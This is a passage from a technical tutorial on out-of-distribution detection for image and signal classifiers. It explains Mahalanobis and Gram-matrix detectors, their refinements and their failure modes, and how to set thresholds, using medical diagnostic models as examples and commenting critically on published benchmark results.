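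This helps if the distance drops more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, describe this larger drop as an empirical finding, and the formula does not guarantee it. Suppose the two features in the example were the input itself. With ε = 0.1, the point (1, 1) moves to (0.9, 0.9) and its score drops from 1.1 to 0.9, while (1, −1) moves to (0.9, −0.9) and its score drops from 10 to 8.1, so the gap between the scores shrinks. The benefit must therefore come from how trained networks respond to small input changes, and a developer should check that it occurs in a new model.

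The other refinement scores the input at several layers and adds up the results:

s(x) = α_1 s_1(x) + … + α_L s_L(x)

Each layer has its own means and covariance. Logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, fits the weights α using examples of in-distribution and OOD images.

Lee and colleagues tested each refinement on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers from SVHN as the OOD images. ODIN, an earlier method, also perturbs the input, but to raise the highest softmax probability.

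| Score | Detection rate at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| With input perturbation | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| With several layers | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| With both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

These results made the method popular, but they date from 2018 and come from tests on tiny everyday photographs. The plain distance did much worse than ODIN, and most of the success came from the refinements, either of which alone brought the detection rate above 90%.

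Perturbation makes the detector slower because it requires a backward pass through the network to get the gradient and another forward pass to score the perturbed image. Lee and colleagues repeat this for every layer. An app that can only run the classifier forwards cannot use perturbation.

### Tuning without OOD data

The plain score has only a threshold to tune. The refinements add ε and a weight for each layer. For the results in the table above, Lee and colleagues chose these settings using 1,000 images of house numbers from SVHN, then tested the detector on other SVHN images.

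For developers who have no such images, Lee and colleagues also tried tuning the detector on adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes an image like those in the training data and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The table compares detection rates at 95% acceptance for the two kinds of tuning. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

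| Network and training data | OOD test set | Tuned on images from the OOD test source | Tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5% | 62.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4% | 91.4% |

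For tuning, FGSM images sometimes worked as well as real OOD images and sometimes much worse, and a developer could not have predicted which from the in-distribution data. Lee and colleagues say their detector tuned on adversarial images outperforms ODIN tuned on OOD images, but this does not hold for all three SVHN rows in the table, where ODIN's rates were 86.6%, 62.7% and 70.6%.

Park and colleagues followed the FGSM suggestion when setting the perturbation size for their diagnostic models. However, faces and adversarial skin images differ from ordinary skin images in different ways, so the best perturbation size for detecting one may not be the best for detecting the other.

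A simpler option is to leave out any step that needs OOD data. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) omits the weighted combination of layers, citing reports that tuning on one OOD set biases a detector towards that set. Another option is to weight every layer equally. Score sizes can differ between layers, so it makes sense to standardise each layer's score first, by subtracting its mean on the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.

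### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate from the training data. A matrix computed from n examples has a rank of at most n − 1. If a rare lesion class had 100 images and its own covariance matrix, the estimated variance would therefore be zero in at least 925 of the 1,024 independent directions. The matrix would then have no inverse, which the formula for d_c requires.

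There are two common ways around this, and both can go wrong. A pseudoinverse ignores the directions with zero variance, so an OOD input can deviate in them without raising its score. The other method adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. If the constant is 0.00001, a deviation of 0.1 in one of these directions adds 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000 to the squared distance, so a new but ordinary image of the rare lesion could get a very high score.

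Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how the covariance estimate affects a detector for text. They trained a language model to classify users' requests, with only five examples per class, and then computed the shared covariance of its 768 features. The AUROC was 84.98% when they used 60 requests to estimate the covariance and 98.92% when they used about 30,000, with most of the improvement coming from the first 400. The network was the same each time, so the lower AUROC was due to the poor covariance estimate rather than the features.

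Their remedy, called shrinkage, blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − a)Σ + a · v · I

Here v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and a is a number between 0 and 1. This gives every direction some variance. In the two-feature example, a = 0.1 lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.72 and the score of (1, −1) from 10 to 7.1, while the score of (1, 1) stays near 1.2. The detector becomes slightly less sensitive to inputs that break the usual correlation between features, but it relies less on small variance estimates that may be wrong.

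With a = 0.1, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 85.13% to 94.39% on the same requests, and from 71.39% to 94.94% when Talur and colleagues grouped them into three broad classes. The Ledoit-Wolf formula, which calculates a from the data, did almost as well, so a doesn't have to be tuned on OOD examples. Setting all correlations to zero also worked nearly as well, at 93.87% and 94.79%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from avoiding a bad inverse of the covariance matrix. On another dataset with 1,500 requests, shrinkage made almost no difference.

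A shared covariance avoids most of the shortage because every training image contributes to it. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses one for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with 0.00001 added to the diagonal. It calculates the means and covariance from a validation set instead of the training set. This may estimate the spread more realistically, since a network can fit its training examples more tightly than new ones, but it uses fewer examples. The Mahalanobis score did better than the study's output-based scores on recordings with an altered sampling rate, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode.

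However, a shared covariance mostly reflects the common classes. Suppose 90% of the training images are moles with a variance of 1 in some feature, and 10% are melanomas with a variance of 4. The shared variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. If the features are Gaussian and the detector rejects squared distances above 4, it accepts about 95% of all images, as intended, but it rejects 25% of the melanomas and only 2% of the moles. A developer can find such an imbalance by counting rejected held-out images separately for each class.

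Separate covariances remove this bias if every class has plenty of images. Anthony and Kamnitsas define one per class for their two-class chest X-ray classifiers. Separate matrices break the exact link with softmax, because fᵀΣ⁻¹f now differs between classes and does not cancel. A class with very spread-out features can also give almost any input a small distance. The full Gaussian formula counteracts this by adding to each squared distance the logarithm of the determinant of Σ_c, which measures the cloud's overall size, but the usual Mahalanobis score omits this term. For a skin model with a few rare classes, a shared matrix with some shrinkage seems the better starting point.

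### Which layer to use

Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last layer, but many later researchers used only the last hidden layer, which feeds the logits. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this choice on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They measured the score after every operation, including each convolution and ReLU, in an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18).

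Anthony and Kamnitsas first tested detection of artificial marks, using a network trained to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung. They made OOD images by pasting a grey square at a random position in held-out X-rays. Larger squares were easier to detect than smaller ones, and the early layers detected them better than the late ones. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth in the network. When the researchers optimised the layer weights for one kind of mark, detection of the other got worse.

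For a more realistic test, they labelled half of the frontal X-rays in CheXpert by hand for pacemakers and other devices. They trained networks to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on X-rays without devices, and used X-rays with pacemakers as OOD inputs. In a separate test, they trained on X-rays of men only and used X-rays of women as OOD inputs.

| Score on ResNet18 | AUROC, unseen pacemakers | AUROC, unseen sex |
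|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| All layers, equal weights | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| All layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 75.1% | 72.2% |

At the last hidden layer, the detector did slightly worse than the softmax baseline and not much better than chance, probably because this layer mainly keeps what the network needs to recognise an effusion, and a pacemaker is of little use for that. Dropping the layer from the equal-weight sum raised the AUROC by six or seven points, which shows that a single poor layer can badly reduce the sum's performance.

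The best single layer for the pacemaker task came after the network's 51st operation, and the best for the sex task came after the 44th. Finding these layers required the OOD images, so 75.1% is an upper limit for a single layer, and a clinic could not count on reaching it. Even that limit is modest, because the detector would score the ordinary X-ray as more unusual than the pacemaker X-ray in about a quarter of all such pairs.

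Anthony and Kamnitsas propose four detectors instead of one combined score, because different inputs stand out at different depths of the network. They cut the network into four parts at the points where it reduces the image's resolution. Within each part, they standardise each layer's score using its training-set mean and standard deviation, then add the standardised scores. An input counts as OOD if any of the four detectors flags it. The deepest part gave an AUROC of 76.1% for pacemakers, and the third part gave 70.8% for sex.

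To compare the whole system with a single score, Anthony and Kamnitsas used balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of in-distribution and OOD images that the system classifies correctly. On both OOD tasks together, the four detectors reached 71.40% using only the scores taken after ReLU. An equal-weight sum without the last hidden layer reached 67.64%, and a sum with optimised weights reached 68.14%. They searched for the four thresholds using the OOD images and describe the result as an upper bound.

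Using several detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If four independent detectors each accept 95% of ordinary images, only about 81% of those images pass all four. For the four to accept 95% together, each would have to accept about 98.7%, which makes each less sensitive. Detectors on the same network will raise some of their false alarms on the same images, so the loss should be smaller, but a developer still has to set the thresholds jointly.

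### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at why the score does poorly on OOD inputs that resemble the training data. They split the squared distance into contributions from independent directions in feature space:

d = l_1²/λ_1 + l_2²/λ_2 + … + l_D²/λ_D

Here l_i is the deviation along direction i, and λ_i is the variance in that direction. In the example with two features, the variance is 1.8 along the line where both rise together and 0.2 across it, so (1, −1) scores 2/0.2 = 10. Dividing by the variance puts all directions on the same scale, including those that don't help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

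In a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 images as OOD data, only the 120 directions with the largest variances separated the two groups. The other directions added similar amounts to both groups' scores, which made the difference harder to detect. If 1,000 such directions have Gaussian values, they add about 1,000 to every score, with random variation of about 45 either way. That variation can easily hide a real difference of 30 in the useful directions.

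Ren and colleagues therefore subtract a background distance:

relative d_c(x) = d_c(x) − d_0(x)

d_0 uses a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, ignoring the class labels. Directions in which all classes have the same mean and spread contribute nearly equally to d_c and d_0, so subtracting d_0 from d_c mostly cancels their contribution. The new score is again the smallest difference over the classes, and it has no settings to tune. It raised the AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 53.10% to 68.98% for DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria.

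The gain was smaller or absent on most of the large pretrained networks Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task. For an image transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the relative score gave 93.09% and the plain score 94.42%. They suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the useless directions.

In the DNA experiment, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.20% early in training to 85.71% at the end, but the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10%. A developer who updates a classifier should therefore test the detector again, even if the new classifier is more accurate.

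Subtracting the background can also hide obvious outliers. If the example had a third feature, with a variance of 1, a mean of 0 in both classes and no correlation with the other two, a value of 20 in that feature would add 400 to both d_c and d_0. The relative score would not change, but the plain score would flag the input. This matters for consumer apps, where some unfamiliar inputs will be nothing like the training data.

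*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the plain and relative Mahalanobis scores on 44 networks trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the relative score detected 58.2% of OOD images and the plain score 57.5%, on average over five OOD datasets. But with a ResNet50, the relative score detected only 37.5% and the plain score 50.5%.

### Normalising the features

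Müller and Hein traced the plain score's uneven performance to the length of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared features. If the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, vectors of the same class would have roughly the same length. In several networks where the score worked badly, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

In these networks, images with short feature vectors got low scores whether or not they were familiar. Black or single-colour images often produce weak responses throughout the network and therefore short vectors. This explains why the method can accept a blank picture. In a medical app, this might be a photograph taken with the lens covered.

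Their repair, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length:

f′(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

The developer does this for all training inputs before computing the means and covariance, and the detector does it for every new input. It requires no retraining or tuning. On the 44 ImageNet networks, the average detection rate at 95% acceptance rose from 57.5% to 65.1%, and 41 of the networks improved. Two of the three exceptions were image transformers whose vectors already had well-behaved lengths, and the third was a ResNet50.

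Müller and Hein also tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours. They counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. With one transformer, SwinV2, the plain score failed 10 of the 17 tests and the normalised score failed none.

Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. When the threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution images, the rejected ones came from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the plain score and 728 with the normalised score. This suggests that the shared covariance fitted more of the classes after normalisation, though still not all equally well.

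The improvement was smaller for the kind of network the lung model uses. With a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, the detection rate rose only from 23.4% to 25.5%. Normalisation also discards the overall size of the features. An input whose features have the usual proportions but are ten times too large looks ordinary after the division, whereas the plain score would flag it.

### Using the distances to all classes

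Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a term to the normalised score. Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather closely around their mean, and the class means tend towards equal distances from one another, a pattern known as neural collapse. An in-distribution input is then close to one mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary widely. An OOD input is more likely to be fairly far from every class. In the convention used here, where a high score means "unfamiliar", their formula is

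s(x) = smallest d_c(x) − α · variance of d_1(x), …, d_C(x)

On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the AUROC was 80.24% for the plain distance, 87.75% for the normalised distance, 88.64% for the new score and 59.91% for the variance alone. The extra term raises the AUROC by less than a point over the normalised distance, and it reintroduces the tuning problem, because Kim and Yoon chose α on OOD validation images. They also tried a ratio-based version that needs no α, and on a ResNet50 it did about as well as the tuned one (88.40% compared with 88.24%).

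The variance term may be risky for a model with two classes, such as the Parkinson's model. The variance of two numbers is the square of half their difference. For two equally common Gaussian classes, half the difference between d_1 and d_2 equals the gap between the logits, so the new term lowers the score when softmax confidence is high. In the example with two features, α = 0.05 would give (−4, 4) a score of 160 − 522 = −362 and (1, 1) a score of 1 − 20 = −19, so the outlier would look more familiar than the ordinary point.

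Kim and Yoon normalise the features first, which limits how large the distances can become, and choose α to suit that scale, so the real effect should be milder than in this example. In their smallest test, which had ten classes, the AUROC rose from 90.80% to 91.12%. That gain is too small to justify adding the term to a two-class diagnostic model without first testing it on that model.

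## Building a Gram-matrix detector

The Mahalanobis detector averages each channel's activations, its values at different positions in the image, before it measures distance. This discards how the activations are spread over the image and which channels respond in the same places. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020) describes a detector that keeps some of this information. It also uses the classifier's prediction. When the skin model labels a face a vascular lesion, the detector compares the face with the training images that got the same label, and gives it a high score if the network's layers responded to it in ways they never did to those images.

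### What channel averages miss

A layer's output can be written as a table F_l with a row for each channel and a column for each position. A layer with 64 channels, each a 28 × 28 grid, gives 64 rows and 784 columns. The Gram matrix of layer l is

G_l = F_l F_lᵀ

To get the entry for channels i and j, the detector multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products. The entry is large when both channels have large activations at the same positions. On the diagonal, where i = j, each entry is the sum of one channel's squared activations.

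Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions. In one image, both channels have the activations (1, 1, 1), and in another, the channels have (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). Each channel averages 1 in both images, so a detector that uses only averages cannot tell them apart. The Gram entries for channel 1 with itself, channel 1 with channel 2, and channel 2 with itself are 3, 3 and 3 for the first image and 9, 0 and 9 for the second. The entries of 9 are larger because each channel's activation is concentrated at one position, and the 0 means that the two channels are never both active at the same position.

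The Gram matrix still discards absolute position. The activations (0, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 0) also give 9, 0 and 9. Losing position is usually harmless for skin lesions, which can appear anywhere in a photograph. Programs that copy the style of one picture onto another use Gram matrices to describe textures and patterns.

The same calculation works for the Parkinson's model, with moments in time as the columns. Each entry is a sum over the columns, so a recording twice as long has entries roughly twice as large. Recordings must therefore have the same length, or the developer must divide each entry by the number of columns.

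### Higher orders

Sastry and Oore repeat the calculation with the activations raised to a power p, then take the p-th root of each entry:

G_l^p = (F_l^p (F_l^p)ᵀ)^(1/p)

The power and the root apply to each number separately. Sastry and Oore use every p from 1 to 10 and call each result the Gram matrix of order p. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019), explains that they use these powers because some OOD images went undetected when many tiny activations added up to ordinary Gram values.

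For example, a channel with a single activation of 3 has a diagonal entry of 9 at order 1, and so does a channel with an activation of 0.5 at 36 positions (36 × 0.25 = 9). The first channel's entry stays at 9 at higher orders, while the second's falls to 1.5 at order 2 and 0.36 at order 10. As p increases, a diagonal entry approaches the square of the channel's largest activation, so weak background responses contribute less.

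High orders can produce numbers too large for the computer's number format. At order 10, the diagonal entries involve 20th powers. An activation of 100 would give 10⁴⁰, but the largest standard single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Half precision, which saves memory on phones, has a maximum of 65,504, so even an activation of 2 would be too large. The documentation for *Gram* in the scio software library recommends going no higher than order 8, because higher orders bring little or no improvement. The library ignores entries that overflow. If all of an image's entries overflow, its score is 0, and the detector treats it as perfectly normal.

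### Ranges, deviations and the total score

The developer runs the training images through the trained classifier and groups them by predicted class. For each class, layer, order and matrix entry, the detector stores the smallest and largest values. The matrix is symmetric, so the detector needs only the diagonal and the entries on one side of it.

When a new image arrives, the detector looks up the ranges for its predicted class and measures how far each entry g falls outside its range:

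δ(g) = 0 if min ≤ g ≤ max

δ(g) = (min − g)/|min| if g < min

δ(g) = (g − max)/|max| if g > max

Suppose a new image has Gram-matrix entries of 10, 3 and 5, and their ranges are 4 to 6, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3. The first entry contributes (10 − 6)/6 = 0.67, the second contributes nothing and the third contributes (5 − 3)/3 = 0.67, so the deviation is 1.33. Dividing by the limit keeps entries with large values from dominating the sum.

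Under this formula, an entry below its range can add at most 1, because activations are never negative after a ReLU, while an entry above its range can add any amount. A photograph taken with the lens covered, which produces weak responses, may therefore get a lower score than an equally unusual image with strong responses.

Limits close to zero can also inflate the deviation. The code that the Vector Institute published under the title of the 2019 paper adds 0.000001 to each limit before dividing. If two channels never responded together in a class's training images, the upper limit of their entry is 0. A value of 0.01 there in a new image would add 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000 to the deviation.

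The detector adds up the deviations of all entries and orders in a layer to get δ_l(x). Layers differ in their number of channels and positions, so their deviations are on different scales. The total deviation corrects for this:

Δ(x) = δ_1(x)/E[δ_1] + … + δ_L(x)/E[δ_L]

E[δ_l] is the average deviation of layer l on a validation set, for which Sastry and Oore take a random 10% of the in-distribution images not used in training. If an image has a deviation of 1.33 in a layer where the average is 0.5, and 22 in a layer where it is 20, dividing each deviation by its layer's average gives a total of 2.67 + 1.1 = 3.77. A plain sum would be 23.33, nearly all of it from the second layer, where the image is only slightly unusual. After the division, each layer's deviation averages 1 on the validation set, so a typical in-distribution image has a total of about the number of layers.

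An image counts as OOD if its total exceeds a threshold that 95% of in-distribution images stay below. The method needs no OOD examples, input perturbation or backward pass. Park and colleagues applied it to all hidden layers of their three diagnostic models and included higher-order Gram matrices.

### Computing cost

The Gram matrix of a layer with 1,024 channels, such as the last one in the skin model, has 1,024 × 1,025/2 = 524,800 distinct entries. With ten orders, seven classes and two limits per entry, the detector would have to store about 73 million numbers for this layer alone, or roughly 290 megabytes in single precision.

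Sastry and Oore therefore sum each row of the matrix and store a range only for each sum. This leaves 1,024 sums per order and class, or about 143,000 stored numbers for the layer. Using the sums instead of all entries changed the results by less than 0.5%, usually much less, and the published detection rates are based on the sums.

Summing can also save computing time, because a detector that sums each row before taking the root doesn't need to form the full matrix. It can add the channels together at each position and multiply each channel by that total. However, opposite deviations can cancel. For example, a row with the entries 9 and 1 has the same sum as a row with 5 and 5. The small measured difference suggests that this rarely affected the outcome on the photographs Sastry and Oore tested.

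### Odd training images and rare classes

A minimum or maximum depends on a single training image. If one mislabelled or badly lit photograph has a value of 12 for the entry whose other training values all lie between 4 and 6, the range becomes 4 to 12. The new image's value of 10 then no longer counts as unusual, and the image's deviation drops from 1.33 to 0.67. This effect follows directly from the formula, but no published test measures how often it happens in medical training sets.

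Small classes have the opposite problem, in that ordinary images often fall outside the ranges. For a class with n training images, a given value from a new image of the same distribution has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside its range, because it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and the first and last are outside the range. That is about 2% for a class with 100 images and 0.04% for one with 5,000. With 1,024 row sums at each of ten orders, an ordinary image would fall outside about 203 ranges in the small class and 4 in the large one.

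Images from rare classes should therefore cause more false alarms. Sastry and Oore use the same validation average for every class, so dividing by it does not correct the imbalance. Counting false alarms per class, as with the Mahalanobis detector, would reveal it. The rare classes' narrow ranges may also help detect some OOD inputs. Vascular lesions are rare in the skin model's training data, so the detector probably compared the faces with fairly narrow ranges.

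Adding training images can make the detector worse, because it widens the range between the minimum and maximum values. According to DEEL's *Gram method*, a notebook for the OODEEL software library, many familiar images and a significant part of the OOD ones then score exactly zero. DEEL therefore replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles, which stabilize as the dataset grows.

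With these percentiles, the detector caught about 96% of SVHN house numbers for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A harder test used a network trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4, with digits 5 to 9 as OOD images. The detector caught only about 13% of these, with an AUROC of 63.7%, although it used the 20th and 80th percentiles. The notebook also takes its in-distribution test digits from the training set, which should have made the task easier.

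Quantiles also prevent a division by zero, which is why scio uses the 10th and 90th percentiles. The formula for the total divides by each layer's average deviation on the validation images, and this average is 0 if a few extreme training images widen all of the layer's ranges so far that no validation image falls outside them. Quantiles give rare classes less protection, because in a class of 100 images, one odd photograph makes up 1% of the data.

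### Which parts of the detector matter

In the 2019 version, Sastry and Oore compared the ranges with a more conventional measure, (g − mean)²/variance, and tested both measures with and without the division by each layer's validation average. The table gives the average detection rate at 95% acceptance over 24 far-OOD tests with networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN.

| How the detector measures deviation | Divided by layer averages | Plain sum of layers |
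|---|---|---|
| Distance outside the minimum and maximum | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Squared distance from the mean | 89.9% | 83.3% |

Both design choices helped on average. Sastry and Oore say the mean did worse because Gram entries do not strictly follow a Gaussian distribution, so a measure that assumes one also gives ordinary images high scores. The ranges do not depend on the shape of the distribution between their limits. There were exceptions, such as networks trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where the distance from the mean caught about 94% of OOD images and the ranges caught 80% to 86%.

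The products of different channels mattered little. With ranges and layer averages, the average detection rate was 95.4% for the diagonal entries alone, 95.6% for the other entries and 95.7% for the full matrix. Most of the detector's success in these tests therefore did not depend on which channels respond together, although this information distinguishes a Gram matrix from a list of single-channel statistics. Sastry and Oore still recommend the full matrix because each part sometimes did well where the other did not. A diagonal-only version would need no more storage than the row sums.

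Higher orders raised the detection rate in 24 of 28 tests, although most of the improvement was reached by about order 4. Even powers helped more than odd ones in most tests. Sastry and Oore also built detectors from one block of layers at a time and found that early blocks generally separated OOD images better than late ones, with a larger advantage for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. The advantage of early blocks is consistent with the Mahalanobis detector's results on chest X-rays, where the last hidden layer was a poor choice.

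### Results on near and far inputs

Sastry and Oore compared their detector, which used no OOD data, with a Mahalanobis detector tuned on samples of each OOD dataset. Their detector beat all its competitors in 22 of 32 far-OOD tests, roughly tied in 7 and finished second in 3. The table shows detection rates at 95% acceptance for a few of these tests and for all four near-OOD tests, which pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

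| Network and training data | OOD test set | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD samples | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 41.0% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 80.8% |
| ResNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 98.4% | 85.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
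| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 40.3% | 14.5% | 26.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |

Sastry and Oore may have listed too low a detection rate for the Mahalanobis detector on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. They give 87.8%, compared with 97.6% for their Gram detector. Lee and colleagues had reported 96.4% for the Mahalanobis detector on this pair. Sastry and Oore used the networks that Lee and colleagues released, and both papers give the Mahalanobis detector an AUROC of 99.1%. If 96.4% is correct, the Gram detector's lead on this pair is about one percentage point instead of ten.

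On near-OOD images, the Gram detector did worse than the softmax baseline in all four tests. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that it is meant for far-OOD inputs and does not perform well on near ones. *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) describes the same weakness.

Sastry and Oore suspect that the ranges are too crude a measure of deviation, and that a better measure could make better use of the same matrices. They doubt another possible explanation, that Gram matrices describe style and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs in much the same style. Copying styles with Gram matrices works poorly on ResNets and DenseNets, yet the detector did slightly better on these networks than on VGG, an older type. Higher-order matrices can also differ between images whose order-1 matrices are similar.

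The ablations partly support this. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the layer averages raised the detection rate on CIFAR-100 from 32.8% to 42.2% but lowered the average rate on far-OOD images. Higher orders made detection worse on this pair. Settings that work best for faces or traffic noise may therefore be wrong for images from another clinic, and a developer who tunes the detector only on far-OOD inputs would not notice.

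Changing the classifier's training can help more. Sastry and Oore tested networks trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a classifier to give all classes equal probability on unrelated images. For such a network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax probability alone detected 73.9% of CIFAR-100 images, the Gram detector 38.9% and the two combined 72.9%. The combination outperformed both methods when a CIFAR-100 network was tested on cropped scene photographs. Softmax detected 69.5% of these, Gram 69.7% and the combination 83.1%, so each method detected images that the other missed.

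### Gram-OOD*

Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020) simplified the method for skin images in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers* and named the result Gram-OOD*. It uses only the outputs of activation layers such as ReLU, drops the higher-order Gram matrices and rescales the values within each layer.

Neto, Pacheco and Luvizon (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Sound Events Classifiers Using Gram Matrix Feature-Wise Correlations*, write out the steps. The detector computes the order-1 Gram matrix of a layer and adds up each row to get one value ĝ_k per channel. It then rescales these values:

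g̃_k = (ĝ_k − smallest ĝ)/(largest ĝ − smallest ĝ)

The smallest value in the layer becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. As before, the method then stores a range for each rescaled value, computes a deviation for each layer and divides the deviations by the validation averages. The printed deviation formula uses the unscaled ĝ_k with the ranges of the rescaled values. This appears to be a misprint, since the two are on different scales.

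Rescaling turns row sums of 12, 3 and 6, for example, into 1, 0 and 0.33. If every activation in the layer doubles, the sums rise fourfold to 48, 12 and 24, but the rescaled values stay the same. Rescaling removes differences in overall response strength, which a change of lighting or contrast might cause, and keeps the relative strengths of the channels. However, the detector can no longer flag an input merely because all its responses are too strong or too weak. Normalising the feature vector has the same drawback in the Mahalanobis detector.

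An unusual value in one channel can change the rescaled values of the others. If the first row sum in the example rises from 12 to 120, its rescaled value stays at 1, but the third channel's falls from 0.33 to 0.03. The detector can detect the change only if 0.03 lies outside the third channel's range.

The Vector Institute code for a ResNet-34 records six outputs in each of the network's 16 blocks and computes Gram matrices of ten orders for each output, which makes 960 matrices per image. Gram-OOD* would need only 32, one for each of the two outputs per block that come directly after a ReLU.

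Pacheco and colleagues report that Gram-OOD* was generally better and faster on skin classifiers. In their presentation of the work, they say that rescaling plays a key role in combining the layers. Comparing only the two complete detectors could not show this, because they differ in three ways. A developer working with lung sounds or motion data should test each change separately, since higher-order Gram matrices may still be useful there.

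### Later adaptations and software

Neto and colleagues turned Gram-OOD* into a classifier for recordings of places such as airports and streets. It calculates the total deviation for every class and chooses the class with the smallest total. It selects layers by measuring how well each layer's deviations separate recordings of a class from those of other classes. This selection requires no OOD data, but the layers that separate known classes best may not be the best for detecting unknown inputs.

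On a three-class task, this classifier raised average accuracy across four networks from 92.0% to 93.3%. On a ten-class task, Neto and colleagues report a gain of about 3 percentage points, but the accuracies they list for the four networks average 63.1% with this classifier and 61.5% with the ordinary ones, a gain of about 1.6 points. Gram values evidently contain some information about the class of a sound, but these experiments did not test OOD detection.

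Other adaptations change less of the method. *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (2020) uses only order-1 matrices to look for signals unlike those in its training data. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) uses the rescaled version and also adjusts the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, to bring the total deviation closer to its value for well-behaved data.

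Software libraries also differ from the published method, sometimes in ways that change the score. Activations can be negative before a ReLU, which can make Gram entries negative at odd orders. Raising a negative number to a fractional power normally returns an error value. The scio library replaces the entry with its absolute value, while pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gram* takes the root of the absolute value and then restores the minus sign.

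The pytorch-ood version differs from the paper in other ways. It groups training images by their true labels instead of the predicted ones and leaves out the validation averages. It also appears to pool the row sums of all channels into one range per layer, order and class, and then compare the total over all channels with that range. If a layer has 64 channels with row sums between 5 and 15, the total for an ordinary image is around 640, far above the upper limit of 15. The score would then mostly measure the overall strength of the layer's response.

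Parts of this code come from the OpenOOD benchmark. Published results for "the Gram detector" may therefore come from different detectors, depending on the software used. A developer can check an implementation by running it on a small case with a known answer, such as the three entries above that have a deviation of 1.33.

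## Setting the threshold and testing a detector

Before an app can use a Mahalanobis or Gram score, the developer has to choose a threshold and then measure how well the resulting rule works. Both steps need data that neither the classifier nor the detector has used.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of in-distribution scores, which Park and colleagues used for their Gram and energy detectors. To find it, the developer holds back some in-distribution inputs, scores them with the finished detector and sorts the scores. With 200 inputs, the 190th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the ten inputs above it are false alarms.

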